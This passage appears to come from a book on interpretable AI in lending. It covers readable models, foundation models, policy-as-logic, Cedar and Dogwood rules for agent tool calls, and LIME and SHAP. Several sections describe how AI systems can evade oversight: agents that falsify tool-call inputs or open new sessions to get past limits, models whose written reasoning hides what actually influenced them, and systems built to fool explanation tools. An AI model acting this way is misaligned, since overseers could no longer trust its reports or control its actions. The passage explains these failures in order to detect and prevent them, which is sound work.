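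Across all the datasets, the EBM did worse than the credit results suggest. It would beat the top-rated neural network on only about one dataset in six, according to the benchmark's ratings. Those ratings count only wins, but Erickson and colleagues also measured the margins. The best method's error was on average 14.4% lower than the EBM's and 8.3% lower than that of LightGBM, which adds up many decision trees. The EBM figures come from averaging several trained copies, so a lender that wanted a single set of curves might get slightly worse results.

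Readable models' strongest competitors on accuracy are now foundation models for tables. These neural networks are trained in advance on huge numbers of tables, often artificial ones, so that they can make predictions from a new table without further training. In Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), the user supplies the new case along with old cases and their outcomes. The network compares them in one pass and returns a weighted average of the old outcomes. It handles up to a million rows, and without tuning it outperformed every other model on the TabArena benchmark, including tuned combinations of models. The weights come from a network with 53 million parameters, so a reader cannot tell why one old case counted more than another, even though the heavily weighted cases may look like precedents.

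*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compares 33 methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults. TabPFN-3 had the highest average AUC, 0.764. CatBoost, the best of the conventional methods that add up many trees, reached 0.750, and logistic regression reached 0.715. TabPFN-3 therefore ranked about 49 more pairs correctly than logistic regression out of every 1,000 pairs of one defaulter and one repayer. Its lead over CatBoost is less certain. A statistical test gave a 57% probability that TabPFN-3 was better by more than 0.01 and a 43% probability that the difference was smaller.

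The gap of 0.049 is therefore the most direct recent estimate of how much accuracy a simple readable model loses in lending. It probably overstates the loss for a good readable model, because Baesens and colleagues did not test an EBM, a points-based score or an optimal tree. TabArena's results on credit card defaults, a dataset that both benchmarks use, suggest that an EBM's curves would recover much of the lost accuracy. However, TabArena's published results predate TabPFN-3, so the EBM's shortfall against the best model is probably larger now than in the table above.

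When Baesens and colleagues removed defaulters until only 0.25% of borrowers defaulted, TabPFN-3's lead over logistic regression shrank from 0.067 to 0.029, and logistic regression overtook CatBoost. Logistic regression also predicted the overall default rate more accurately. Its average prediction was within 0.1 percentage points of the true rate, whereas TabPFN-3 predicted too few defaults on all 14 datasets, by 1.4 points on average. A lender can correct this with a separate adjustment, but would need to do so before telling an applicant that her risk is 27%.

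Foundation models do not always perform best. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) reports that XGBoost, another method that adds up many trees, outscored TabPFN-3 on two large collections of intensive-care records, by 0.819 to 0.792 on one and 0.792 to 0.759 on the other. Neither model is readable, so these results do not directly support Rudin's case.

Readable models also differ in accuracy. Billa and colleagues tested nine readable methods for predicting numbers and seven for predicting categories, on 216 datasets in total. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, were the most accurate at predicting numbers. For categories, such as default or repayment, no method was consistently ahead, and the characteristics of a dataset did not reliably indicate which would do best. *XNNTab* (2025) reports macro F1, an accuracy measure that runs from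 0 to 1, and its results show ordinary decision trees scoring close to XGBoost on one dataset (0.735 against 0.750) but well below it on another (0.448 against 0.638).

These results are consistent with Rudin's literal claim, since a readable model is sometimes almost as accurate as an opaque one, and credit data provides some of the best examples. They contradict the stronger claim that readable models match opaque ones on structured data in general. The evidence for small losses in accuracy comes mainly from EBMs with many curves. Neither TabArena nor the study by Baesens and colleagues measured how much accuracy a lender would lose by using a score short enough to print in a letter.

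Rudin proposes that organizations introducing an opaque model should have to report how accurate readable alternatives are. A lender can compare the two on its own loans and express the difference in money. Suppose each model approves 700 of the applicants the lender set aside for testing, and 35 of those the readable model approves default, compared with 32 for the opaque one. If a default costs €4,000 on average, the readable model costs an extra €12,000 per 700 loans. The lender can weigh this against the cost of explaining and defending the opaque model's decisions.

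### Images, language and open-ended tasks

The argument for readable models depends on inputs that already mean something, such as the columns of a table. A scanned payslip consists of millions of pixels, and no rule about the brightness of one pixel would help anyone check how a program read the income. Rudin agrees that limiting the number of inputs makes no sense for pixels and that images need a different definition of interpretability. One proposal is a network that compares parts of a picture with parts of its training examples. It might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because the head and throat resemble those of known sparrows. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the opaque networks they are based on. The network uses these comparisons to calculate its answer, but it learns its own measure of similarity, which is harder for a reader to check than a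 debt ratio. Concept bottleneck models instead make a network predict named concepts before it decides.

Language causes the same difficulty. An employer might write that a contract "will in all likelihood be renewed", and a points-based score can use this only after a person or another program has turned it into a fact. Open-ended tasks, such as drafting a reply to a complaint, also lack the fixed set of outcomes that all four types of model need. The training formulas count or measure errors against a known answer, but a good reply can take many forms. For these tasks, a readable model can at most handle a later step, such as deciding whether a complaint qualifies for a refund once its facts are known.

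### Gaming, trade secrets and effort

Applicants who know how the score works can try to lower it without becoming safer borrowers. The applicant could spread one of her debts over a longer period, which would cut her monthly payments from €900 to €840 but raise the total she has to repay. Her score would drop from 3 points to 1 and her predicted risk from 50% to 12%.

Rudin replies that if people can game a system, it was probably badly designed, and that a better credit score should mean a more reliable borrower. In this case the lender could add total debt to the score, or replace the sharp change at 35% with a gradual curve. The reply is weaker for fraud detection, where a published list of warning signs would help fraudsters avoid them even if every sign were accurate. Secrecy also gives limited protection, because a broker who submits hundreds of applications can work out the main thresholds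 from the results, and European lenders have to explain their decisions to applicants.

Companies that sell predictions could lose revenue by switching to readable models, because they can charge for every use of a secret model, but anyone who has seen a three-rule list can apply it for free. Rudin notes that COMPAS might be readable if its owner published it, since its documentation suggests a fairly simple calculation. She considers banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists, and paying developers once for a model that they then release to the public. She accepts that too broad a ban could discourage companies from taking part. Somebody would also have to decide what counts as equally accurate, and the benchmarks show how much this depends on the dataset and the measure.

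Readable models also take more work. Someone has to choose sensible facts and thresholds, inspect the curves and investigate odd results, and Rudin acknowledges that many organizations have no analysts trained to do this. Rudin considers the effort worthwhile in high-stakes decisions because a flawed model costs more than the extra work. Opaque models have since become much easier to use. TabPFN-3, for example, needs no tuning. The same technique may eventually help readable models. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a foundation model from 2024 that estimates all the curves of an additive model in one pass. A lender using it would not have to train the model but would still have to check the curves.

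## Joining a neural network to a rule-based decision

The lender's rules need an income, a debt figure and a length of employment, but applicants send scanned payslips and letters. Fact extraction uses a neural network to get these figures from the documents, then applies the rules to them. The decision therefore depends on how accurately the network extracts the figures. If a language model translated the written policy into rules, the decision also depends on that translation.

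### Policy-as-logic, step by step

In *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026) describe a system of this kind that they built at IBM. Suppose the lender uses it, and in December the applicant writes that she earns €2,400 a month, pays €900 a month on debts and started her job in April.

1. Before any applications arrive, a strong language model translates the written policy into an answer set program, which can handle defaults and exceptions. Nair and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7. The model also writes a schema, which lists the facts the rules need.
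2. For each application, a language model receives the applicant's message and the schema, and returns the facts as structured data: income 2,400, payments 900, months in work 8. It does not see the policy.
3. Ordinary code inserts these facts into the program. The general rule about payments and income becomes a comparison of €900 with 40% of €2,400.
4. A solver finds every outcome that the rules and facts allow. Here the only one is referral to a loan officer.
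5. Ordinary code converts the solver's output into a decision the lender can use.

The last three steps always give the same result for the same facts, so any variation comes from step 2, where the model reads the message. Keeping the policy away from that model also makes it harder for the model to distort a fact to favour an outcome, and it saves computation. An airline question took about 1,200 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), compared with 11,700 when the model read the whole policy.

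The solver can return several outcomes if the policy is ambiguous. The airline's rules did not specify which bag travels free when a passenger's bags have different weights, so 94 of the 300 airline questions had two or three possible fees. Nair and colleagues added an instruction to choose the lowest fee. The developers made that choice, not the airline, so an auditor would need to find it in the record.

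### Results on fees, taxes, trades and conduct

Nair and colleagues compared their system with prompting, in which a language model reads the whole policy and answers directly. They tested both methods with the same four models, which had 8 to 120 billion parameters. Only exact matches counted as correct, so a fee that was off by one dollar was wrong. The table shows the share of correct answers.

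| Task | Best result from prompting | Rules, three larger models | Rules, smallest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline ticket and baggage fees | 0.38 | 0.94 to 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Income tax | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Rule violations in basketball trades | 0.39 | 0.48 to 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Workplace conduct | 0.96 | 0.94 to 0.97 | 0.93 |

They also reworded every question in six ways, for example by adding distracting details or a frustrated tone. On the tax questions, the prompted models got every reworded version wrong, while the rule-based system still answered 24% to 29% of them correctly.

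The comparison favours the rules in two ways. Claude Opus 4.7, a much stronger model than the four tested, wrote the rules. The prompted models' visible answers to the airline questions also averaged only about 65 tokens, which leaves little room to work out a fee with several parts. A current frontier model that reasons at length would probably narrow the gap, but it would still have to read the whole policy each time and would not produce a list of the rules it applied.

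The low tax scores seem to come from the translated rules. All four models scored 0.31 overall, and each scored 0.58 on the easiest questions, 0.28 on the next level and 0.07 on the hardest. Models of such different ability are unlikely to misread the same number of cases. But they all used the same translated rules, and Nair and colleagues acknowledge that some of their rule programs have gaps.

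### When a term calls for judgement

The rules gave no systematic advantage on the workplace-conduct task, which involves deciding whether a message is safe under a company's policy. Nair and colleagues distinguish criteria based on knowledge, such as the weight of a bag, from criteria based on belief, such as whether somebody intends harm. If a criterion depends on belief, the language model makes the difficult decision when it produces the "fact", before the rules are applied.

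Suppose the lender replaced its 12-month condition with "refuse if employment is not stable". The schema would then contain a yes-or-no entry for stable employment, which the model would fill in after reading her employer's letter. The trace would show that her employment was not stable, that the rule refuses such applicants and that the software refused her. Each line would be accurate as a record, but the trace would not show why the model interpreted the letter as evidence of unstable employment.

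However, the conduct test does not isolate the effect of judgement. Its rules were also very simple, such as a ban on working under the influence of drugs or alcohol, so the solver had almost nothing to combine. Prompting was already right about 95% of the time, which left little room for improvement.

Rules can still help if a policy combines several judgements. *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) splits such policies into narrow questions for a small language model and combines the answers with ordinary code. In one task, a customer-service agent should escalate a case once the customer has raised the same unresolved problem at least three times. The language model judges whether messages concern the same problem, and code can do the counting. With GPT-5.4 nano, splitting the policy raised accuracy on this task from 0.56 to 0.82. On three other tasks, accuracy rose from 0.38–0.60 to 0.78–0.87.

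The answers also became more consistent. Mazza and Levi ran one task, about identifying items on a screen, five times. Two models that used the narrow questions changed their answer at least once on 5% to 7% of the examples. GPT-5.5, which received the whole policy and reasoned at length, did so on 37%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 26%. Consistency matters because an applicant who would get a different answer on a second attempt has good grounds to complain.

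The lender could likewise replace "stable employment" with questions about whether the contract is permanent and whether a probation period has ended. An auditor could then see which answer counted against her. Someone still has to decide whether these questions capture what the policy means by "stable". In SCOPE, a strong language model labels the additional training examples, and Mazza and Levi accept that the program's correctness depends on that model's interpretation of the policy.

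### A wrong fact in a valid trace

Suppose the network misreads the applicant's income of €2,400 as €2,040. Her calculated debt ratio becomes 44%, and the system refuses the loan under Rule 1, even though every step after the reading is valid. Only a comparison with her payslip would show that her application should have gone to a loan officer.

Nair and colleagues give similar examples from their smallest model, Granite 4.1 8B:

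- It recorded a flight from Wuhan to Portland as a domestic American route, which produced a fee of $2,249 instead of $2,314.
- It copied business receipts of $29,314 as $29,114, and the tax result was wrong by $1,956. That is far more than the tax on $200, so the error may have pushed the case across some threshold.
- It entered a basketball player's new salary of $30 million as the salary under his old contract, which had been $16 million, and the system missed a violation.

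Rare errors add up when a decision needs several facts. If the network reads each of five facts correctly 98% of the time and the errors are independent, about 10% of cases (1 − 0.98<sup>5</sup>) contain at least one wrong fact. To bring this down to 1%, the network would have to read each fact correctly about 99.8% of the time. Real errors often occur together, since a blurred scan can spoil several figures at once. If they always occurred together, only 2% of cases would contain errors, but all five facts would be wrong in those cases.

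Many errors in the facts do not change the decision. The applicant's payments are calculated as more than 40% of her income only if the network reads her income as less than €2,250, so a reading of €2,300 would still send her to an officer. Reading it too high would not get her approved, because she would still fail the 12-month condition. The lender can calculate such limits for every application and have a person check the figures close to them. This check would miss a reading of €2,040, which is well below the limit, so the lender should also compare the income on every refusal under Rule 1 with the payslip.

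Such checks rely on the stored link between each fact and its source document. Nair and colleagues list tracing a decision back to the original text as future work. The lender could also show the applicant the extracted facts and ask her to confirm them before the rules run. She would notice a wrong income, but she might say nothing if the network had overstated it.

### Errors in translating the policy

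A mistranslated rule affects everyone it covers, not just one applicant as a misread payslip does. Amazon sells a service, Automated Reasoning checks, that uses language models to translate a company's policy into logic and then checks a chatbot's answers against that logic. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, reported that the service was more than 99% sound. An, Bayless and colleagues published a fuller evaluation under the same title in 2026.

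Suppose the lender's chatbot is about to tell an applicant, "You have worked for only 8 months, so we will refuse you." The service translates this into a premise (8 months in work) and a conclusion (refusal). A solver then checks whether the conclusion follows from the premise and the lender's rules. The refusal does not follow, because an applicant with 8 months in work is refused at a debt ratio of 45% but goes to an officer at 37.5%. The service returns both cases, so the chatbot can ask about her debts before it answers.

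The service guards against faulty translations of the chatbot's answer by having three language models translate it separately. A solver then checks whether the translations are logically equivalent, so they can differ in wording. By default all three must agree. Otherwise, the service reports that the answer is ambiguous.

An and colleagues tested this method on 563 answers about written policies, three times each, with no human correcting the translated policies. The table compares the method with a single translation and with a language model that judged the answers directly. Precision is the share of approved answers that were correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that were approved.

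| Method | Soundness | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three translations that must agree | 99.4% | 94.4% | 14.9% |
| One translation | 98.4% | 92.2% | 28.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended thinking | 97.1% | 92.7% | 55.0% |

"Soundness" here is a weaker measure than in the proofs about Cedar. It is the share of all 1,689 decisions that were not wrong approvals. The service approved 179 answers, and 10 of those approvals, about one in 18, were wrong. As a share of all decisions, the error rate is only 0.6%. A service that approved nothing would score 100%. An and colleagues acknowledge that the measure rewards abstaining, so they also report recall. They argue that in regulated industries a wrong approval is far worse than sending a correct answer to a person. Even so, agreement among the three translations raised precision by only about two percentage points and cut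 recall almost in half.

Human review of the translated policy helped more. The team spent several hours correcting the translation of an airline's refund policy. On a test of 62 answers, recall rose from 25% to 45.5%, and wrong approvals fell from two to none. The reviewers had seen about two thirds of the test cases while they worked, so the improvement on new questions may be smaller.

One correction shows that a translation can be wrong even when each sentence looks right. The policy began with a general rule that passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated get no refund, and listed exceptions later. The language model translated the general rule as one without exceptions. When a tester asked about a passenger whom the airline had refused to board, the service reported that the situation was impossible and displayed the two contradictory rules.

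Repeated translation works less well if the translations are scattered or share a mistake. In *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization*, Hou, Erata and colleagues (2026) generate ten translations of a text and group those that are logically equivalent. If one group clearly dominates, it is probably right. If the translations are spread over many groups, the largest is no longer reliable, so the method merges the two largest groups or discards the example. They trained a small model on the selected translations, which raised its rate of correct first attempts on a standard set of logic problems from 15.6% to 44.1%. A lender could not rely on a translator of that quality without review, though larger current models should do better.

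*FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) checks the translation of an English sentence into logic by using a hand-built grammar rather than more language models. The program analyses the sentence, derives the logical readings that the grammar allows, and uses a solver to check whether the proposed translation matches one of them. When Clark and Katz used it to filter translations before a reasoning task, the system abstained on some problems and answered the rest correctly.

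The grammar often allows more than one reading. Clark and Katz cite reviews that found legitimate ambiguity in up to 48% of the sentences in some collections. "One officer must review every refusal" could mean that a single officer reviews them all, or that each refusal needs review by an officer, who may differ from one refusal to the next. The program would accept either translation, so the lender would still have to choose. Its logic also has no arithmetic, so it could not check the 40% limit.

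### Concept bottlenecks and leaked information

A concept bottleneck model is a trained system that divides the work in a similar way. A network predicts scores for a fixed list of named concepts, and a second, usually simpler, component calculates the outcome from those scores alone. For a loan decision, the concepts might include "stable job" and "low debts". A loan officer can inspect the scores, correct one that looks wrong and see how the outcome changes.

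The scores can carry information that their names do not reveal, which researchers call leakage. Suppose the lender trains both parts together on letters from employers. Among applicants with stable jobs, the network learns to score those whose coworkers usually repay at 0.90 and the rest at 0.70. If anything above 0.5 counts as "stable", all these scores are correct. But the second part can learn to approve only applicants who score above 0.80. Two people whose records both show "stable job: yes" can then get different decisions, because the score also contains information about their employers.

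Correcting a concept can then change a decision unexpectedly. If an officer changes a refused applicant's score from 0.70 to 1.00 to confirm that her job is stable, the system approves her, even though her job was already recorded as stable. Leakage could also let information that the lender must not use affect the decision. For example, an employer's name might indicate nationality, and an auditor who saw only the list of concepts would miss it.

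Leakage is most likely when the list of concepts omits something that helps predict the outcome, because training then rewards the network for passing it on in some other way. The lender can add the missing concept, train the network on the concepts alone before training the second part, or round each score to yes or no before the second part uses it. Rounding removes the difference between 0.70 and 0.90, which may make the model less accurate. Policy-as-logic mostly avoids this kind of leakage because its rules receive definite facts, such as "8 months", rather than scores.

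### Right answers from wrong concepts

A network can learn concepts that lead to the right outcomes but do not match their names, even if each concept has a definite yes-or-no value. This is called a reasoning shortcut. It can happen when developers keep the rules fixed and train the network only on final outcomes to avoid labelling every fact by hand.

Take Rule 2, which approves an applicant who has both a debt ratio of at most 35% and 12 months in work. A network has to learn these two facts from documents, and its training data shows only whether Rule 2 approved each person. Suppose it confuses them, and reports the length of employment as "low debts" and the debt ratio as "long employment". Because the rule requires both, exchanging them never changes the result:

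| True debt ratio | True employment | Network's "low debts" | Network's "long employment" | Rule 2 approves? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20 months | Yes | Yes | Yes, correctly |
| 30% | 8 months | No | Yes | No, correctly |
| 38% | 20 months | Yes | No | No, correctly |
| 38% | 8 months | No | No | No, correctly |

The network's outcomes are right in every case, so no test of outcomes can detect the problem. But someone with a ratio of 30% and 8 months in work would read that her debts were too high. She might pay off a loan when she only needed to wait four months.

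Gaps in the training data cause another kind of shortcut. If every past applicant whom Rule 2 rejected had both high debts and a new job, the network can learn to recognize only new jobs and use them as the sign of both concepts. It then decides the old cases correctly but wrongly approves an applicant who has high debts and has held the same job for years.

The most direct remedy is to have people label the facts in a sample of documents, use some of the labels in training, and use the rest to test how accurately the network identifies each fact. Rules that use each fact in a different way also help. Rule 1 depends on the debt ratio alone, so a network trained on the outcomes of both rules could not swap the two facts without making visible mistakes.

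In policy-as-logic, Nair and colleagues do not train the language model on outcomes, so nothing pushes it towards such a shortcut. SCOPE is at greater risk because it starts from wrong final verdicts and searches backwards for the question at fault. Mazza and Levi require every revision to rest on a clause of the policy, and they generate test cases aimed at individual questions. Both measures should help, but their accuracy figures are for final verdicts, which can still be correct when the system uses a shortcut.

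### Rules for an AI agent's tool calls

An AI agent acts through tools, which are programs that let it do things like look up an account or pay out a loan. Rules can decide whether each tool call goes ahead. Amazon's cloud customers have been able to write such rules in Cedar, Amazon's language for permissions, since 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A gateway between the agent and its tools checks every call and blocks any that no rule permits. As long as all its tools are behind the gateway, the agent cannot bypass these rules the way it can ignore an instruction in its prompt.

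The rules still depend on the facts they receive. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of a discount for platinum customers who order at least 50 items. The language model cannot change the customer's status, which comes from a signed-in identity, but it supplies the number of items in its tool call. If the model writes 50 for an order of 5, the rule permits the discount. The lender should therefore have the gateway or the tool take incomes and debts from the lender's database, not from the agent.

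Cedar considers one call at a time, so it cannot require that one step come before another or limit a running total. In August 2026 Amazon released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to earlier calls. In Dogwood the lender could require an officer's approval within the hour before a payout:

```
permit ( principal, action == AgentCore::Action::"pay_out_loan", resource )
when temporal {
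  formerly within 1h AgentCore::Action::"request_approval"::response{
    input.application: context.input.application,
    input.amount:      context.input.amount,
    output.approved:   true
  }
};
```

The two `input` lines require the approval to be for the same application and amount. Without the second line, an agent could get approval for €5,000 and pay out €50,000.

Small differences in wording can change what such rules allow. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes a $5,000 limit on transfers. If the rule adds up completed transfers, an agent can start three $2,000 transfers at once, and all three go through because none has finished yet. If the rule adds up requests, it blocks the third. The drawback of this stricter version is that a failed transfer still uses up part of the limit.

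Amazon also offers a tool that translates written policies into Dogwood. According to AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the tool sets aside rules it cannot express, such as an instruction to "exercise sound professional judgment". For a rule about the content of free text, it can insert a call to a separate classifier, with a confidence threshold. A rule against filing a description that contains a Social Security number therefore depends on a classifier that may be wrong, so the record should include the classifier's score. The tool checks that each rule is well formed and uses existing names, but the company has to check that each one means what the policy's author intended.

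Dogwood gives up some of Cedar's advantages. Cedar's automated analysis does not work on rules about earlier calls, so the lender could not use it to prove that no payout ever happens without approval. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, the rules in Amazon's service cover only one session and look back at most 24 hours. The caller supplies the session identifier, and every count restarts at zero in a new session. A limit of three payouts per session therefore does not prevent an agent that can open new sessions from making more payouts. The lender would have to enforce a daily limit in its payment system.

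### What the record of a tool call explains

To support rules that depend on earlier calls, the service records each call in a session with its action, the identity behind it, and its input and output fields. It marks a permitted call as a response once it finishes and a denied call as an error. An auditor can use this record to establish that the agent requested and received approval before the payout.

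A denial can be less informative. Classmethod's *Confirm policy determination results in LOG_ONLY mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy* reproduces a log entry from December 2025, when the service was still in preview. The entry gives "no determining policies" as the reason for a refusal, which means that Cedar denied the call by default, but it does not show which condition the call failed to meet. AWS now promises, in *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action*, that a reviewer can see why the service blocked a call. The gateway also hides tools that the rules would always forbid. This is good for security, but the log will not show whether an agent would have tried to use them.

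The rules can confirm that a step was done, but not that it was done well. *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev, 2026) discusses drug manufacturers, which must classify every production fault as minor, major or critical. Software can require an agent to choose one of the three before the process continues, and can require a report to the authorities if the agent chooses "critical". It cannot determine whether a fault that the agent classified as minor was in fact critical. Rombach and colleagues propose using the formal process to determine which steps are available and checking separately for errors of content.

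The log could show that the agent asked an officer to approve the loan, that the officer refused and that the agent then sent the applicant a letter. It would not show why the agent showed the officer the applicant's payslip but not her employer's letter. The agent may have written down a reason at the time, but that helps an auditor only if it is the reason that led to the choice.

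## Judging the evidence when an opaque network decides

A lender may have good reason to keep an opaque network if, for example, no readable model judges employers' letters well enough. Suppose it refuses the applicant because the network scores her at 0.62 and approval requires 0.70. No list of rules produced that score, but the lender can still rerun the network with different facts, read any reasoning that a language model wrote before answering, or examine the calculations inside the network. Each method yields an apparent reason for the refusal, so each needs a test of whether that reason is faithful to how the network produced the score.

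### LIME and SHAP on one loan score

Feature attribution gives each input fact a number for its influence on one particular output. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, imitates the network near one applicant with a linear formula:

1. Invent applicants who differ slightly from her.
2. Run the network on each of them.
3. Give more weight to those who resemble her most.
4. Find the linear formula with the smallest weighted squared error on these applicants.

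To keep the arithmetic short, we assume the network uses only her debt ratio (37.5%) and her months in work (8), and that LIME generates four artificial applicants equally close to her.

| Debt ratio | Months in work | Network's score |
|---|---|---|
| 36.5% | 6 | 0.62 |
| 36.5% | 10 | 0.66 |
| 38.5% | 6 | 0.58 |
| 38.5% | 10 | 0.62 |

The average score falls from 0.64 to 0.60 when the ratio rises by two points, so each point lowers it by 0.02. The average rises from 0.60 to 0.64 with four more months in work, so each month adds 0.01. The formula is therefore 0.62 − 0.02 × (ratio − 37.5) + 0.01 × (months − 8).

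SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, instead divides the difference between her score and a reference score among her facts. It uses a rule that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of cooperation. Take a reference applicant with a debt ratio of 30% and 24 months in work:

| | 24 months (reference) | 8 months (hers) |
|---|---|---|
| **30% (reference)** | 0.80 | 0.76 |
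| **37.5% (hers)** | 0.72 | 0.62 |

Changing the reference applicant's debt ratio to hers lowers the score by 0.08 if it is changed before employment, and by 0.14 if it is changed after. The debt ratio's contribution is the average, −0.11. Changing employment lowers the score by 0.04 if it comes first and by 0.10 if it comes second, so its contribution is −0.07. Together they account for the full 0.18 drop from 0.80 to 0.62.

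With *n* facts, the contribution of fact *i* is the sum, over every set *S* of the other facts, of

|*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! × (score with *S* and *i* changed − score with only *S* changed).

The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which the facts in *S* change first and *i* changes next. The number of possible sets *S* doubles with each added fact, so SHAP software usually samples them or uses a shortcut for a particular type of model.

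### How an attribution can mislead

SHAP's result depends on the reference applicant. If the lender uses someone with a debt ratio of 38% and 24 months in work, the network's score for that person is 0.71, and changing only the time in work to 8 months lowers it to 0.61. The applicant's debt ratio now contributes +0.01 and her employment −0.10. Her debts were the main reason for the low score and are now a small point in her favour, although neither she nor the network has changed. Both calculations are correct, but they compare her with different people. In practice the reference is often a sample of past applicants, and an auditor cannot interpret the numbers without knowing who was in it.

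LIME's result depends on how far the invented applicants are from the real one. Suppose the network, like the additive model's curve for time in work, treats 11 months as risky because of one employer's contracts. At her debt ratio, it returns 0.59 for 5 months in work and 0.56 for 11. An analyst who compares people three months either side of her would conclude that each extra month lowers the output by 0.005, whereas in the first analysis, which used a range of two months, each extra month raised it by 0.01. LIME also normally picks its invented applicants at random, so two runs can give different results unless the lender fixes and records the random seed.

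Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, measure LIME's faithfulness as the average squared gap between the formula's output and the network's. The first formula fits its four invented applicants perfectly, but it predicts 0.65 at 11 months, where the network returns 0.56. The lender should therefore measure the gap on applicants that LIME did not use to fit the formula. SHAP has no comparable built-in check. Its contributions always add up to the difference between the two scores, so this is no evidence that they describe the network well.

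A dishonest lender could also build a system that deceives LIME and SHAP. Both methods run the network on invented people, some of them implausible, such as a 22-year-old who has held the same job for 20 years. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in 2020 that a system can learn to recognize such cases and pass them to a harmless model, while a discriminatory model decides the real ones. The attribution then describes the harmless model. An auditor can guard against this by checking decisions on real records as well. A lender could also mislead people without changing the model, by trying several reference groups and reporting the one that gives the most acceptable reasons.

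### Showing that a decision was wrong

Even a faithful and stable attribution may not help a loan applicant overturn a refusal. Freiesleben and colleagues consider a borrower who learns from LIME that asking for a larger loan would raise her chance of approval. She reasonably objects that this makes no sense. They prove that if her intuition is right and the simple formula LIME uses to approximate the model fits it closely enough, the model must be inaccurate somewhere near her case, though it may still be right about her.

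With the 11-month contracts, for example, an attribution in which longer employment counts against the applicant exposes a real flaw in the network. But the flaw concerns people with 11 months in work, and her score at 8 months could be accurate. Freiesleben and colleagues reach similar conclusions about counterfactual explanations and about Anchors, a method that looks for a small set of facts that nearly always produces the same decision in similar cases. Intuitions can also be wrong. A lender may refuse a 17-year-old and approve an otherwise identical 18-year-old because only the 18-year-old can legally sign the contract.

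They count a refusal as wrong on the facts if the applicant's true chance of repayment, given those facts, is above the lender's own threshold. It is wrong in a stronger sense if she would in fact have repaid. They then identify three types of evidence that can justify reversing it:

- **Conflicting models.** The lender trains 100 models by the same procedure, varying only choices such as the random starting value. If 60 refuse her and 40 approve her, at least 40 are wrong about her, whatever the right decision is. A lender that happened to pick one of them had at least a 40% chance of deciding her case wrongly.
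- **Incorrect facts.** The applicant shows that her income was misread, and the network approves her when somebody enters the right figure.
- **Missing facts.** She produces something the network never considered, such as a signed permanent contract.

None of this requires anyone to understand the network, but the lender must train extra models, show the applicant her data and let her try other inputs. The first type of evidence is also one-sided, because even if all 100 models refuse her, they may all have learned the same mistake.

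Incorrect facts are easy to miss in a counterfactual explanation. A letter telling the applicant to cut her monthly payments may accurately describe the network's behaviour without revealing that the lender has the wrong income on file. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) also describes such explanations as an inefficient way to find errors in data or computation.

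Freiesleben and colleagues ask only whether a decision is right by the lender's own standards and set aside challenges to those standards. If an attribution shows that nationality lowered an applicant's score, she may have a discrimination claim even if the network predicted her repayment correctly. The attribution would be a reason to investigate. Rerunning the network with only her nationality changed would give better evidence, because it uses the network's actual output instead of an approximation, but it could still miss an indirect effect of nationality through her employer's name.

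### Planting a hint in the file

When a language model handles the application, it may write out a series of reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. It might write that the applicant's contract ends in March, so her income is uncertain and the lender should refuse. This looks much more like a reason than a list of contributions does. Each word the model writes also becomes part of the input for the next, so the chain of thought can influence the decision. But the model can refuse for some other reason and still write a plausible justification first.

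To test for this, researchers add a hint to the input. The lender could run the same file 100 times unchanged and 100 times with a note that the branch manager expects a refusal. Suppose the model refuses 30 times without the note and 70 times with it. As long as the note never makes a refusal less likely, it caused about 40 of the 70 refusals. If the written reasoning mentions the note in only 10 cases, then the note changed the result without being mentioned in roughly 30 or more.

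Early versions of the test used multiple-choice questions. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues found that models explained their answers without mentioning a planted bias that had influenced those answers. Anthropic repeated the test in 2025 on models trained to reason at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. For particular kinds of hint the rate was often below 20%, and *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites that lower figure. Those models are now well out of date.

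A hint test measures how often reasoning omits one known influence. It cannot show whether the reasoning in the applicant's file is faithful, and a model that always mentions the manager's note might still leave out her employer's name. An August 2026 study, *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered*, suggests that the hint's position matters too. A lender should therefore plant its hints where a real influence could occur, such as in an officer's comment or an attached letter.

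### Testing the reasoning behind one decision

Other tests apply to a single file. In 2023 Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short, or removed steps from it, to see whether its answer depended on the text. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* instead inserts an error to see how the model responds. If the lender changes "8 months" to "18 months" in the model's reasoning and the model still refuses the applicant because she has not worked long enough, that line did not determine the decision. The study reports that models sometimes bypass inserted errors, and that how much the text influences the answer depends on the difficulty of the task.

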